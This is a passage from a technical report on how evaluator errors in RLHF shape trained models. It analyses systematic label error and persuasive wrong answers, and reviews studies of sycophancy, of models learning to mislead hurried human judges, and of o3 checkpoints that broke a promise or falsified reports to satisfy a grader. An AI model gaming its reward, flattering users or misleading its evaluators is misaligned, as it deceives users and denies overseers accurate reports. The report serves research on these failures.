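| Systematic error | 20% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

A small set of labels can't separate a very noisy evaluator from an indifferent one, and real labels probably come from both. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) places annotators' answers on a spectrum from genuine preferences to answers with no opinion behind them. In two RLHF datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency leaned in particular directions, whereas people without an opinion who picked at random would mostly have added noise. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the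 majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Hiring more annotators doesn't correct a mistake they all make. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' working conditions can shift their preferences in the same direction, which biases the learned reward even if each person judges independently. High agreement would not rule this out, since a shared bias makes people agree.

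Treating the bias as noise doesn't help either. Models often allow for human error with a single "rationality" parameter, which sets how closely choices follow the reward. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls this inadequate for real feedback, because people depart from the reward in systematic ways. Changing the parameter scales every gap between rewards up or down, but it can't turn a preference for H into a preference for B.

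### A wrong but persuasive response

Suppose that W, the wrong but persuasive response in the worked example, persuades the evaluator, who scores it at 3.

| Response | Probability under the sampling policy | Intended reward r* | Evaluator's reward r_h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| H, best an annotator could write | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| B, better than that | 0.05 | 2 | 0.5 |
| W, wrong but persuasive | 0.10 | −1 | 3 |

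With unlimited data, training without a drift penalty selects W, which scores 3 lower than B and 2 lower than H on the intended reward. If "always B" is the comparator, the three parts of the equation are −2.5, 1.5 and 4, which add up to 3. The −2.5 means the learned policy beats the comparator by the evaluator's standard. The guarantee therefore holds, even though the policy gives the worst of the four responses.

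Pessimism doesn't prevent this, because W has plenty of evidence behind it. Even with 150 pairs, W's lower bound is about 0.95, compared with 0.20 for H.

If the sampling policy had never written W, training would have selected H. A wider pool can therefore add mistakes that the evaluator can't see, along with answers that no annotator could write. In this example it adds both, and the evaluator misjudges both.

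Sampling new responses after training with this evaluator makes the problem worse. One round of training with β = 1 raises W's probability from 10% to 63% and lowers B's from 5% to 2.6%, whereas accurate labels raised B's to 24%. The coverage coefficient for "always B" rises from 20 to about 39, so the next batch contains less evidence about the best response than the first did.

The table assumes that a reward model has learned r_h perfectly and picks the highest-scoring of several sampled responses.

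| Responses sampled | Chance of choosing W | Average evaluator's reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 34% | 1.41 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 81% | 2.62 | −0.63 |
| 64 | 99.9% | 3.00 | −1.00 |

Choosing between two samples improves the result, because it removes many ordinary responses and W is still uncommon. With more samples, W nearly always appears and the average intended reward falls. The evaluator's reward keeps rising, so someone who tracked only that would see steady progress.

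Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a common error of this kind, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them as well as possible, so a shortage of data plays no part. Let g(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In this report's notation, training under a drift penalty changes the rate of agreement by

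Cov(g(y), exp(r̂(y)/β)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's responses, and Z is the average of exp(r̂(y)/β) over them. Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing responses have a higher average value of exp(r̂/β) than the other responses. When the penalty is strong, this depends mainly on whether they have a higher average reward. As the penalty weakens, a few agreeing responses with very high scores can dominate their average value of exp(r̂/β).

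Shapira and colleagues trace that reward back to the labels. If evaluators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula, agreeing responses get the higher average reward exactly when evaluators prefer them on average, measured in log-odds. Evaluators can favor agreement in most comparisons and still give it the lower average reward, because a few strong preferences for a correction can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement.

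To see how often this happens, they wrote prompts containing a user's mistake and, for each, sampled 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger number of samples made agreement more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the others.

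Evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models better at misleading people is weaker than it first appeared. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They gave people three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. After RLHF, the share of outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but accuracy barely improved. In the experiment with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, people accepted 70.2% of wrong answers, up from 46.7% before RLHF.

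Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed Wen and colleagues' code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the three experiments and found no support for the original claims. Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore poor evidence of how often standard training leads models to mislead people, though the reviewers don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to do so.

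### How poor coverage magnifies label errors

Wrong labels do more damage when they concern a rare response, so coverage and judgment also interact. In 1,000 pairs from the worked example, B appears in 95 and wins about 82 if the labels follow the intended reward. Reversing 35 of those wins leaves B with about half, so it looks roughly as good as A, its most frequent opponent. Those 35 reversals are 3.5% of the labels, and the percentage would be the same in a dataset a thousand times larger. If B made up 20% of the sampled responses instead of 5%, about 12% of the labels would have to be reversed for the same effect.

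Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove a bound with this property. They keep Zhu and colleagues' linear rewards and pessimism, but let an adversary inspect the data and change up to a share α of the labels. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the loss relative to a comparator is at most

c · √(d · κ) · ( √α + √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n ) ) / γ

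The symbols d, n, δ and γ mean the same as in the earlier theorem, and κ measures coverage. It is based on the ratio of how much the comparator's responses differ from a reference policy's to how much two sampled responses differ from each other, taken in the direction of feature space where this ratio is largest.

More comparisons shrink the term containing n but not the √α term, and poor coverage enlarges both. For the same share of bad labels, reducing κ from 20 to 5 halves the bound on the damage. If the data vary in every direction of the feature space, Zhou and colleagues can replace √α with α/ξ, where ξ is the variation in the least-covered direction.

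Their paper also covers labels flipped at random to protect annotators' privacy. If each label is flipped with known probability q, the term containing n grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2q). Flipping a quarter of the labels doubles it, so the same precision takes four times as many comparisons. At q = 0.45, it takes 100 times as many. As q approaches one half, the number of comparisons needed grows without limit, as it does for an indifferent evaluator.

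An algorithm can try to discard bad labels. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, assume that a known share of the data is corrupt, leave out that share of the comparisons, and fit the reward model to the ones it matches best. Their error bounds also grow as the corrupt share rises and as coverage worsens, although Zhou and colleagues found that the original proof missed a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

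Discarding the labels that fit worst makes sense when mistakes are scattered, but it can backfire when they are consistent. In the worked example, the evaluator picks W over B about 92% of the time, so the labels that fit worst in those pairs are the correct ones. Only about 15% of all labels would differ if the evaluator judged by the intended reward, so an evaluator can be right about most comparisons and still lead training to the worst response.

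All these results are upper limits on the loss, so they leave open whether a better method could avoid the damage. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, prove that in the worst case no method can. Their learner collects labels from M sources in each of K rounds, comparing its current policy's behaviour with that of a fixed reference policy. Over all the rounds, each source's preference probabilities may differ from the correct ones by a total of at most ω. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the learner's total loss is at least the larger of

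√(K/M) and ω

and their algorithm's loss is at most the sum of the two. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and every source is off by 0.05 each time, so that ω is 500. Going from four sources to 100 lowers √(K/M) from 50 to 10 but does nothing about the 500. A learner that pools the labels as if they were unbiased can do much worse, with a loss of up to about ω√K or K, whichever is smaller.

### Why judgment doesn't set a fixed ceiling

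The theory therefore doesn't limit the model to what people can demonstrate, but the result of training does depend on how well the evaluator judges the responses in the data. The equation doesn't support the conclusion that people's skill at judging sets the limit instead.

Suppose the evaluator's score for each response is within e of the intended reward. With enough data, the learned policy is then at most 2e worse than any policy the data cover well, because the evaluator can underrate that policy by at most e and overrate the learned one by at most e. If a well-covered policy has an intended reward of 10 and e is 0.5, the learned policy gets at least 9, even if the evaluator could only write responses worth 3. Since the bound is relative to the best covered policy, better responses in the pool can still lead to a better result.

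This argument depends on e staying small as responses improve. If better responses are harder to judge, e may grow until the guarantee is no longer useful. In the worked example, e is 4 because of W, and the guarantee permits a loss of 8, which covers every possible outcome.

An evaluator can also get the scores wrong without changing which response ranks first. If the evaluator scored B at 1.1 and W at 1, the errors would be 0.9 and 2, but training without a drift penalty would still choose B, because it depends only on which response has the highest score.

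Combining labels averages out random error, and it can also correct systematic errors as long as the evaluators don't share them. If only one evaluator in ten is misled by W and the other nine score it correctly, H beats W in about 80% of comparisons. Shi and colleagues' lower bound allows for the worse case in which all the sources are biased in the same direction.

Knowing where evaluators go wrong also helps. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers feedback that is biased on a subset of prompts. With a limited number of queries, a learner may be unable to tell which of two possible rewards is the true one. A learner that knows which prompts these are can direct its queries accordingly and learn the true reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. However, the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement,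 and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

### Silver and Sutton's argument about prejudgement

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) make a strong case that human judgment does impose a ceiling. They object to rewards based on "human prejudgement", in which a person rates an action before seeing its consequences. For example, an expert might judge a health assistant's advice without knowing whether anyone's health improved. They write that this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent can't discover better strategies that the rater underappreciates.

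Whether they are right depends on why the rater underappreciates the strategy. If the cause is random error, the ceiling isn't impenetrable, because enough labels will reveal the better strategy. Their argument holds if the rater is indifferent, because the labels don't favour the better strategy. It holds even more strongly if the error is systematic. Response B in the worked example is the kind of strategy they have in mind, and no number of labels from that evaluator would lead training to choose it.

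Systematic error by the evaluator can also make the model worse than it was before training, not just put a ceiling on its improvement. Underrating B only loses a possible improvement, but when the evaluator overrates W, one round of training with β = 1 lowers the average intended reward from 0.15 to −0.45.

Later in the essay, Silver and Sutton claim more broadly that in human-centred reinforcement learning, "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". This doesn't follow from their argument about raters. A rater may recognise a good strategy when they see it, even if nobody knew of it before. Their argument applies only to strategies that raters fail to appreciate.

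Their argument is stronger for mistakes that a whole society shares. They suggest that an agent trained to match human experts 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms. More labels from the same period would have reinforced that explanation, and progress required experiments.

Silver and Sutton therefore propose grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an agent's actions, such as exam results for a teaching assistant or measured carbon dioxide levels for an agent working on climate change. People can still provide such rewards. Someone who says a cake was tasty after eating it is reporting a consequence, whereas an expert who rates the recipe before anyone eats the cake is prejudging it. Their main example from mathematics is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs made by people, then generated 100 million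 more by interacting with a formal proving system. The system checks each step, so persuasive writing can't make a false proof pass.

Outside such cases, a grounded reward can differ from the intended one, just as a person's judgment can. If r_h stands for exam results, the same equation applies, and the overrating is whatever part of the score a student gains without learning the language. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' feedback adjust how the agent combines its signals, so the outcome again depends on human judgment. They expect that people could often correct a bad reward gradually, but acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply on an online forum, agrees that such agents could be very powerful but strongly disputes that their designers already know how to make them care about human welfare.

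## Experiments with unreliable evaluators

Researchers can measure how an evaluator's mistakes affect training if they know the right answers and the evaluator doesn't. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) ran such a test in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*. They made both the demonstrations and the comparisons unreliable, then looked at how much a larger model could still learn from each.

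### A small model supervising a larger one

In most experiments, a small language model took the place of people. Ye and colleagues split each training set in half and fine-tuned the small model on correct answers to the first half. It then answered the questions in the second half, often wrongly, and these answers became the larger model's demonstrations.

The judge was another version of the small model, trained to choose between two answers. In each training pair, one answer was correct and the other came from a partly trained copy of the small model.

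| Task | Supervisor's parameters | Larger model's parameters | How the researchers measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 2 billion | 7 billion | Correct final number |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 7 billion | 70 billion | Correct final number |
| Database queries in SQL (BIRD) | 2 billion | 70 billion | Running the query |
| Following instructions and refusing unsafe ones (SaferPaca) | 2 billion | 7 billion | GPT-4o's comparison with a reference answer |

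In all four pairings, the larger model did better than the small model whose answers it had learned to imitate. It still did much worse than the same model trained on correct answers, so there were many mistakes left that the comparisons could fix.

The comparisons fixed few of them. In each round, the larger model wrote six answers to every question, the small model judged them in three pairs, and DPO used the 15% of verdicts in which the small model was most confident. Performance rose slightly, stayed flat or fell. On maths with the smaller supervisor, accuracy was 35.9% after the first round and 34.1% after the fourth. Using all the verdicts gave a lower accuracy, about 32% after one round.

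Ye and colleagues then replaced the judge on this maths task with one that checked answers against the correct solution. DPO now improved the larger model, even though the model had still learned from flawed demonstrations. The original judge had therefore limited the model more than the demonstrations had.

This reverses the pattern in WebGPT, where the imitator was probably worse than its demonstrators and using comparisons made it slightly better than them. One likely reason is that WebGPT's contractors judged answers about as good as those they could write themselves. The small model had to choose between two answers from a model already better than itself, and it had been trained on easier pairs.

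### How the drift penalty blocks improvement

Ye and colleagues explain the failure in terms of β, the strength of the penalty on drift from the starting model. They varied β with a perfect judge, the small model, and an equal mixture of the two. With the perfect judge, weaker penalties produced larger improvements. With the small model as judge, weak penalties made performance worse, and only a narrow range of stronger ones gave any improvement.

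A strong penalty limits the damage from bad comparisons by keeping the model close to its starting point. But the starting model had learned its demonstrator's mistakes, and correcting them required large changes. A penalty strong enough to limit the damage from the judge's errors therefore also preserved many of the demonstrator's mistakes.

The worked example has the same trade-off. Suppose the evaluator scores A, H and B correctly, at 0, 1 and 2, but gives W, the persuasive wrong response, 2.1 instead of −1. The table shows the average intended reward of the best policy under each penalty. The starting model's average is 0.15.

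| Penalty β | With accurate scores | With W scored at 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | −0.53 |

Weakening the penalty always helps when the scores are accurate, but when one score is wrong, the best setting in the table gains only 0.02, and the weakest penalty leaves the model far worse than it started.

### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

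Ye and colleagues propose using comparisons to improve the demonstrations instead of training on the comparisons directly. Each round of their method, iterative label refinement, has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and fine-tune a separate model on each half.
2. Have each model answer the questions from the half it hasn't seen.
3. Ask the judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
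4. Replace the demonstrations that lose, starting with the judge's most confident verdicts and changing at most 15% of the dataset.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the revised dataset.

The split is necessary because a model tends to repeat the mistakes in its own training examples. The last step starts again from the pretrained model, so no penalty keeps the result close to a model that has already learned the old mistakes. A wrong verdict also does limited damage, since it adds one bad answer to the dataset but doesn't create a score for the model to maximise.

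This method beat DPO in all four pairings. The table gives maths accuracy with the smaller supervisor and includes some DPO variants that help to explain the difference.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO on pairs of a demonstration and a model's answer | 36.3% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.8% |
| cDPO, designed for random label errors | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
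| rDPO, also designed for random label errors | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Label refinement might have had an advantage because its judge compared old demonstrations with new answers, which could be easier than comparing two answers from the same model. The second row shows a test of this in which DPO received similar pairs, and its accuracy still fell. The two versions of DPO that allow for random label errors didn't solve the problem either. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because the small model's errors are systematic.

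The small judge's verdicts still contained useful information. When the researchers replaced demonstrations with new answers without consulting the judge, performance fell on every task. Whether the weak judge helped therefore depended on how training used its verdicts.

These experiments tested only DPO and its variants, so they do not show whether PPO with a separate reward model would have the same difficulty. They also used models from 2024, and the gap between the two methods on this maths task was less than four percentage points.

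### Hurried people as supervisors

To check the results with people, Ye and colleagues hired online workers to supervise a 70-billion-parameter model on everyday instructions. The workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations, spending one to two minutes on each, and had 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. They weren't allowed to look anything up. GPT-4o judged the trained models.

Label refinement again did better than DPO over two rounds. With a weak penalty, DPO improved the model quickly at first and then stalled, while with a strong penalty it improved the model slowly.

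However, DPO did help, and the results looked most like the simulations with unreliable demonstrations and *reliable* comparisons. Comparing responses apparently remained fairly easy even in under a minute. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), had described an unmapped wood. Another worker's comparison replaced this with a correct explanation from the model.

Writing therefore limited these people more than judging did, as in WebGPT. The reverse held only when a small model did the judging. Ye and colleagues caution that the errors people make under a time limit may not resemble those they make on tasks that are truly beyond them. A worker who has never heard of random forests may still recognise a plausible definition, but would have fewer clues for judging a long mathematical proof.

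### Approval and correctness after training

In 2024, Wen and colleagues studied how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Chandna and colleagues found bugs in the training code, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they are still a useful example of how to measure the gap between approval and correctness.

The models had 7 billion parameters. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several readers without a time limit had already established the right answer. In the programming task, a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, and problems had 34 tests on average.

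The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which model had written each output, and they earned more for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes for each judgment, and students had ten minutes.

The three set-ups used different rewards during training. One reading set-up used a reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments by people who had no time limit. The other used a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For the programming set-up, the researchers didn't have enough human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

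| Set-up | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. Error rates rose for 71% of evaluators in the first, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so a few unusual evaluators don't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't try less hard either. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds) than on the original model's (540 seconds).

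The first row is the clearest sign of systematic error. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so readers did only slightly better than chance before RLHF. Afterwards they did worse than chance, which random error or indifference alone wouldn't produce.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward, which gave credit only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The researchers took the improvement as evidence that their training code worked.

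Several features of the design make the results hard to generalise. Models with 7 billion parameters have limited room to win approval by becoming more accurate, while a stronger model might do so easily. The time limits were also severe. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,700 words, which few people could read carefully in three minutes.

The programming reward is a further weakness because it did not directly use human judgment. Wen and colleagues defended it by measuring how closely it matched their evaluators' verdicts. The correlation was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between an evaluator and the true result. The reward therefore resembled a hurried programmer's judgment fairly well, but it was also a fixed rule that a model could satisfy without writing a correct program.

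### What labellers believe about the model

A labeller can fully understand two behaviours and still give a harmful preference because of a mistaken belief about the model. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a fast road along a cliff and another shows it taking a slower, safer road. The fast road is better if the trained car will drive perfectly, but not if it sometimes swerves.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) tested whether such beliefs affect people's choices. One group watched a video of a simulated car driving well, another watched a video of it crashing, and a third watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair was faster and the other left more room for error.

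People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The difference was small, and the group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The analysis also left out many responses. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the quality checks. The researchers used 46 from each group and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence.

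To show how much a mistaken belief can cost, Dandekar and colleagues prove a bound for a simplified setting in which the policy obeys every preference:

J(learned policy) ≥ J(best achievable policy) − δ / (1 − γ)

J is the average total reward over a whole task. δ is the largest gap between the value the labeller thinks an action has and its value under the most useful belief about the model. γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If δ is 1 and γ is 0.9, the loss can be as large as 10.

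They also simulated labellers in a small grid world with a goal and two cliffs. When the agent had perfect control, labels from someone who expected it to move at random half the time reduced its average return from 7.92 to 3.47. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from someone who assumed perfect control reduced its average return from −7.36 to −8.45. But with 10% random movement, the agent did better when the labeller wrongly assumed perfect control than when the labeller's belief was accurate.

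A mistaken belief of this kind causes systematic error, since labellers who share it will err in the same direction. It matters most when people judge part of a longer task, because they have to guess what the model will do next. They have less to guess when they compare two finished answers.

### Labels without an opinion behind them

Some labels don't reflect a settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once, and counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They found that 20% of the pairs in the PRISM dataset and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

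In 44 of the inconsistent cases from PRISM, the prompt, response and model were all identical. The researchers sorted these cases by the most likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Kind of evaluator error |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | Mostly indifference |
| A preference formed on the spot | 14 | Random or systematic, depending on what prompted it |
| Confusion or careless reading | 4 | Mostly random |
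| A real but unsettled preference | 1 | Mostly random |

The third column relates their categories to the three kinds of evaluator error. One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. More labels from this person probably wouldn't reveal a hidden preference.

In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were, and the wording of a request could affect its rating. Two requests asked for help with the same dangerous manipulation of a nuclear reactor, and one annotator scored them 100 and 0. If many people react to wording in the same way, their errors are systematic, and a reward model can learn to favour the wording.

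Less consistent annotators also rated harm about 13 points lower on average. Part of this difference may come from the scale, because someone who rates most requests close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

The evidence is less direct for ordinary RLHF comparisons because both datasets use numerical ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better than another. They leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators would produce a better reward model. They chose these datasets because most others don't ask the same person to rate the same response twice, so it is hard to tell how common inconsistency is elsewhere.

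### When fresh samples follow the evaluator's mistakes

Fresh sampling improves coverage, but the proof of its advantage assumes that the preferences are correct. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report a case where a fixed dataset worked better. They trained EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter language model, using a reward model that another group had built.

For the fixed dataset, EuroLLM wrote 64 responses to each prompt before training, and a reward model scored them. The researchers paired the highest-scoring response with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, then trained on these pairs with DPO. In the version with fresh sampling, the model wrote new responses throughout training, and the same reward model scored them.

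On a set of Danish tasks, the average score rose by about 0.6 points with the fixed dataset. With fresh sampling, it stayed within 0.2 points of where it started and varied more. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which the model keeps adapting to the reward model's biases. That would be systematic error, as in the worked example, where an evaluator who overrated W made the next batch of responses worse.

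The result is only suggestive, as the researchers say. The difference is small, it comes from one language, and the version with fresh sampling generated only 16 responses per prompt. The best of 16 responses is usually weaker than the best of 64, which could account for some of the gap.

In the same project, EuroLLM generally gained less from a fixed dataset written by a different, smaller model than from its own responses. The experiment is therefore evidence against repeatedly optimising for a flawed reward model, but not against using responses from the model in training as data.

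### Models that act on beliefs about the evaluator

A model can also learn about the evaluator, and may then do what it expects the evaluator to reward, even on tasks where nobody has compared any responses. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their study comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

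Reward-seeking is hard to detect from behaviour alone. When the evaluator rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking model and a model that pursues the intended goal give the same responses. The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the evaluator and measured how their behaviour changed.

Researchers made two copies of the same model and fine-tuned them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the automatic grader used in training rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that required a tool they had to promise a supervisor not to use.

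The researchers applied this method to an early and a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3. Both came from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar change on a second task, which tempted models to falsify reports.

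The experiments also covered harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of tasks, later checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. When users' and developers' preferences conflicted, the models' choices changed little across checkpoints, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to everything in the documents.

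As a further check, the researchers tested models that another group had trained to exploit flaws in their scoring. One, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Another, based on Kimi K2.5, shifted by an average of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

These experiments are relevant to the harm from systematic evaluator error, but they don't measure how often evaluators make mistakes. A reward-seeking model that has learned an evaluator's bias can exploit it on new tasks. Random error is harder to exploit because nobody can predict which labels will be wrong. The study used an automatic grader and checkpoints without safety training, so the percentages may not hold for human evaluators or released models.

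## When people can judge what they could not produce

RLHF can train a model to outperform its annotators only if they can recognise responses better than those they could write. How often people can do this depends on the task.

### The assumption behind reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) explicitly assume that, for many tasks, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior". By "easier" they mean that evaluation takes less labour, effort or insight.

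If people can judge behaviour they couldn't produce, they can train an agent to do things they can't do themselves. Someone demonstrating a game of Go has to know which moves lead to a win, while someone judging the outcome only has to see who won, and the agent learns which moves were responsible. Leike and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which no human would have recommended but which turned the game in its favour. They also warn that a brilliant move and the exploitation of a loophole can both surprise an evaluator, so a good reward has to distinguish between them.

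They support the assumption with an analogy from computer science. Suppose someone wants a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. With 20 points there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible orders, and every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. Checking a proposed trip only requires confirming that its 20 connections exist and that no point repeats. Most computer scientists believe that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

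The analogy covers only tasks that have a quick check, and people often disagree about whether a given task has one. But RLHF needs less than a full check. If the connections have lengths and the goal is to find the shortest round trip, nobody knows a quick way to confirm in general that a trip is the shortest, but anyone can add up the lengths of two trips and say which is shorter. Comparisons can therefore keep improving a model even when no judge could certify the best answer.

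Leike and colleagues name an exception to their assumption that judging is easier than doing. When the answer is just "yes" or "no", choosing the better answer means answering the question, so judging is just as hard. They argue that judging becomes easier again if the evaluator also asks for an explanation, because checking an explanation is typically easier than finding one. That helps only if the evaluator can spot a bad explanation, and they may not when a response is wrong but persuasive, like W in the worked example.

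Leike and colleagues also list outcomes that people have trouble judging directly. Some are very technical, such as machine code, or very complex, such as a corporate network. Others have delayed effects, such as a new gene in an ecosystem. They say people can't use reward modelling for these tasks without help.

As a remedy, they propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people judge harder ones. To train an agent that writes novels, researchers would first train assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. A person would use the assistants' reports to judge each novel without reading all of it. Each assistant's task must be simpler than writing the novel, and together the assistants must cover everything that matters. If none of them checks the dialogue, the agent can write bad dialogue without losing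 reward.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether mistakes would accumulate from one agent to the next. Suppose each agent's error is 0.1 plus some multiple of the previous agent's error. If the multiple is 0.5, no agent's error exceeds 0.2. If it is 1.5, the tenth agent's error is about 11.

### What makes a response possible to judge

People can judge work they couldn't have done when it has a visible result, a short check or a reliable test, but some work has none of these.

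| What the judge can rely on | Example | What the judge does | What the judge may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible result | A backflip | Watches a clip | Anything the clip doesn't show |
| A short check | A mathematical proof | Confirms that each step follows from earlier ones | A gap in a long or persuasive argument |
| A reliable test | A long program | Runs it on chosen inputs | Faults on other inputs |
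| None of these | A research plan | Predicts how the research would turn out | Whether the plan would work |

The backflip is the easiest case to judge, since a clip of a second or two shows whether the robot lands upright. The same method failed on the game Qbert, possibly because short clips did not show which play was better.

A proof takes longer to judge than a backflip, but the effort of checking it depends on its length, not on how hard it was to discover. Mathematicians may spend a decade looking for the right idea. Once they have written the proof, a reader with the right training can follow the steps without having had the idea.

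In *Automated alignment researchers*, Anthropic considers a future in which models write millions of lines of code that people can't parse. People could still run that code and look at what it does. If a program fails on 1% of inputs, it has a 61% chance of passing 50 tests on random inputs and about a 5% chance of passing 300. Those odds don't apply to a model trained to pass the tests, because it may learn to handle only the kinds of input in the tests.

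*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives an example of a fault that is easy to overlook. A correct database command deletes accounts marked as inactive, while a faulty version leaves out that condition and deletes every account. A test that checked only whether the inactive accounts were gone would pass both.

A research plan has no results until someone carries it out, so the judge has to predict them. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a bottleneck for AI agents that do research, since an agent that can't filter out unsound plans will spend time and computing power on them. They built SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 real research proposals, to test whether language models can judge a method before anyone uses it.

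The same work can become easier to judge later. People can see the result of a research plan once someone has run the experiments, which is why Silver and Sutton object to rewards that people give before they have seen the consequences. But waiting takes time and money, and if a plan should reveal a danger in ten years, its results can't provide a reward today.

### Why it can help to learn the judge first

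*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about what is easier for a neural network to learn. Standard RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons before training the language model, whereas DPO trains the language model on them directly. Standard RLHF usually works better, which Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues find puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and using it to score new responses adds no new human judgments.

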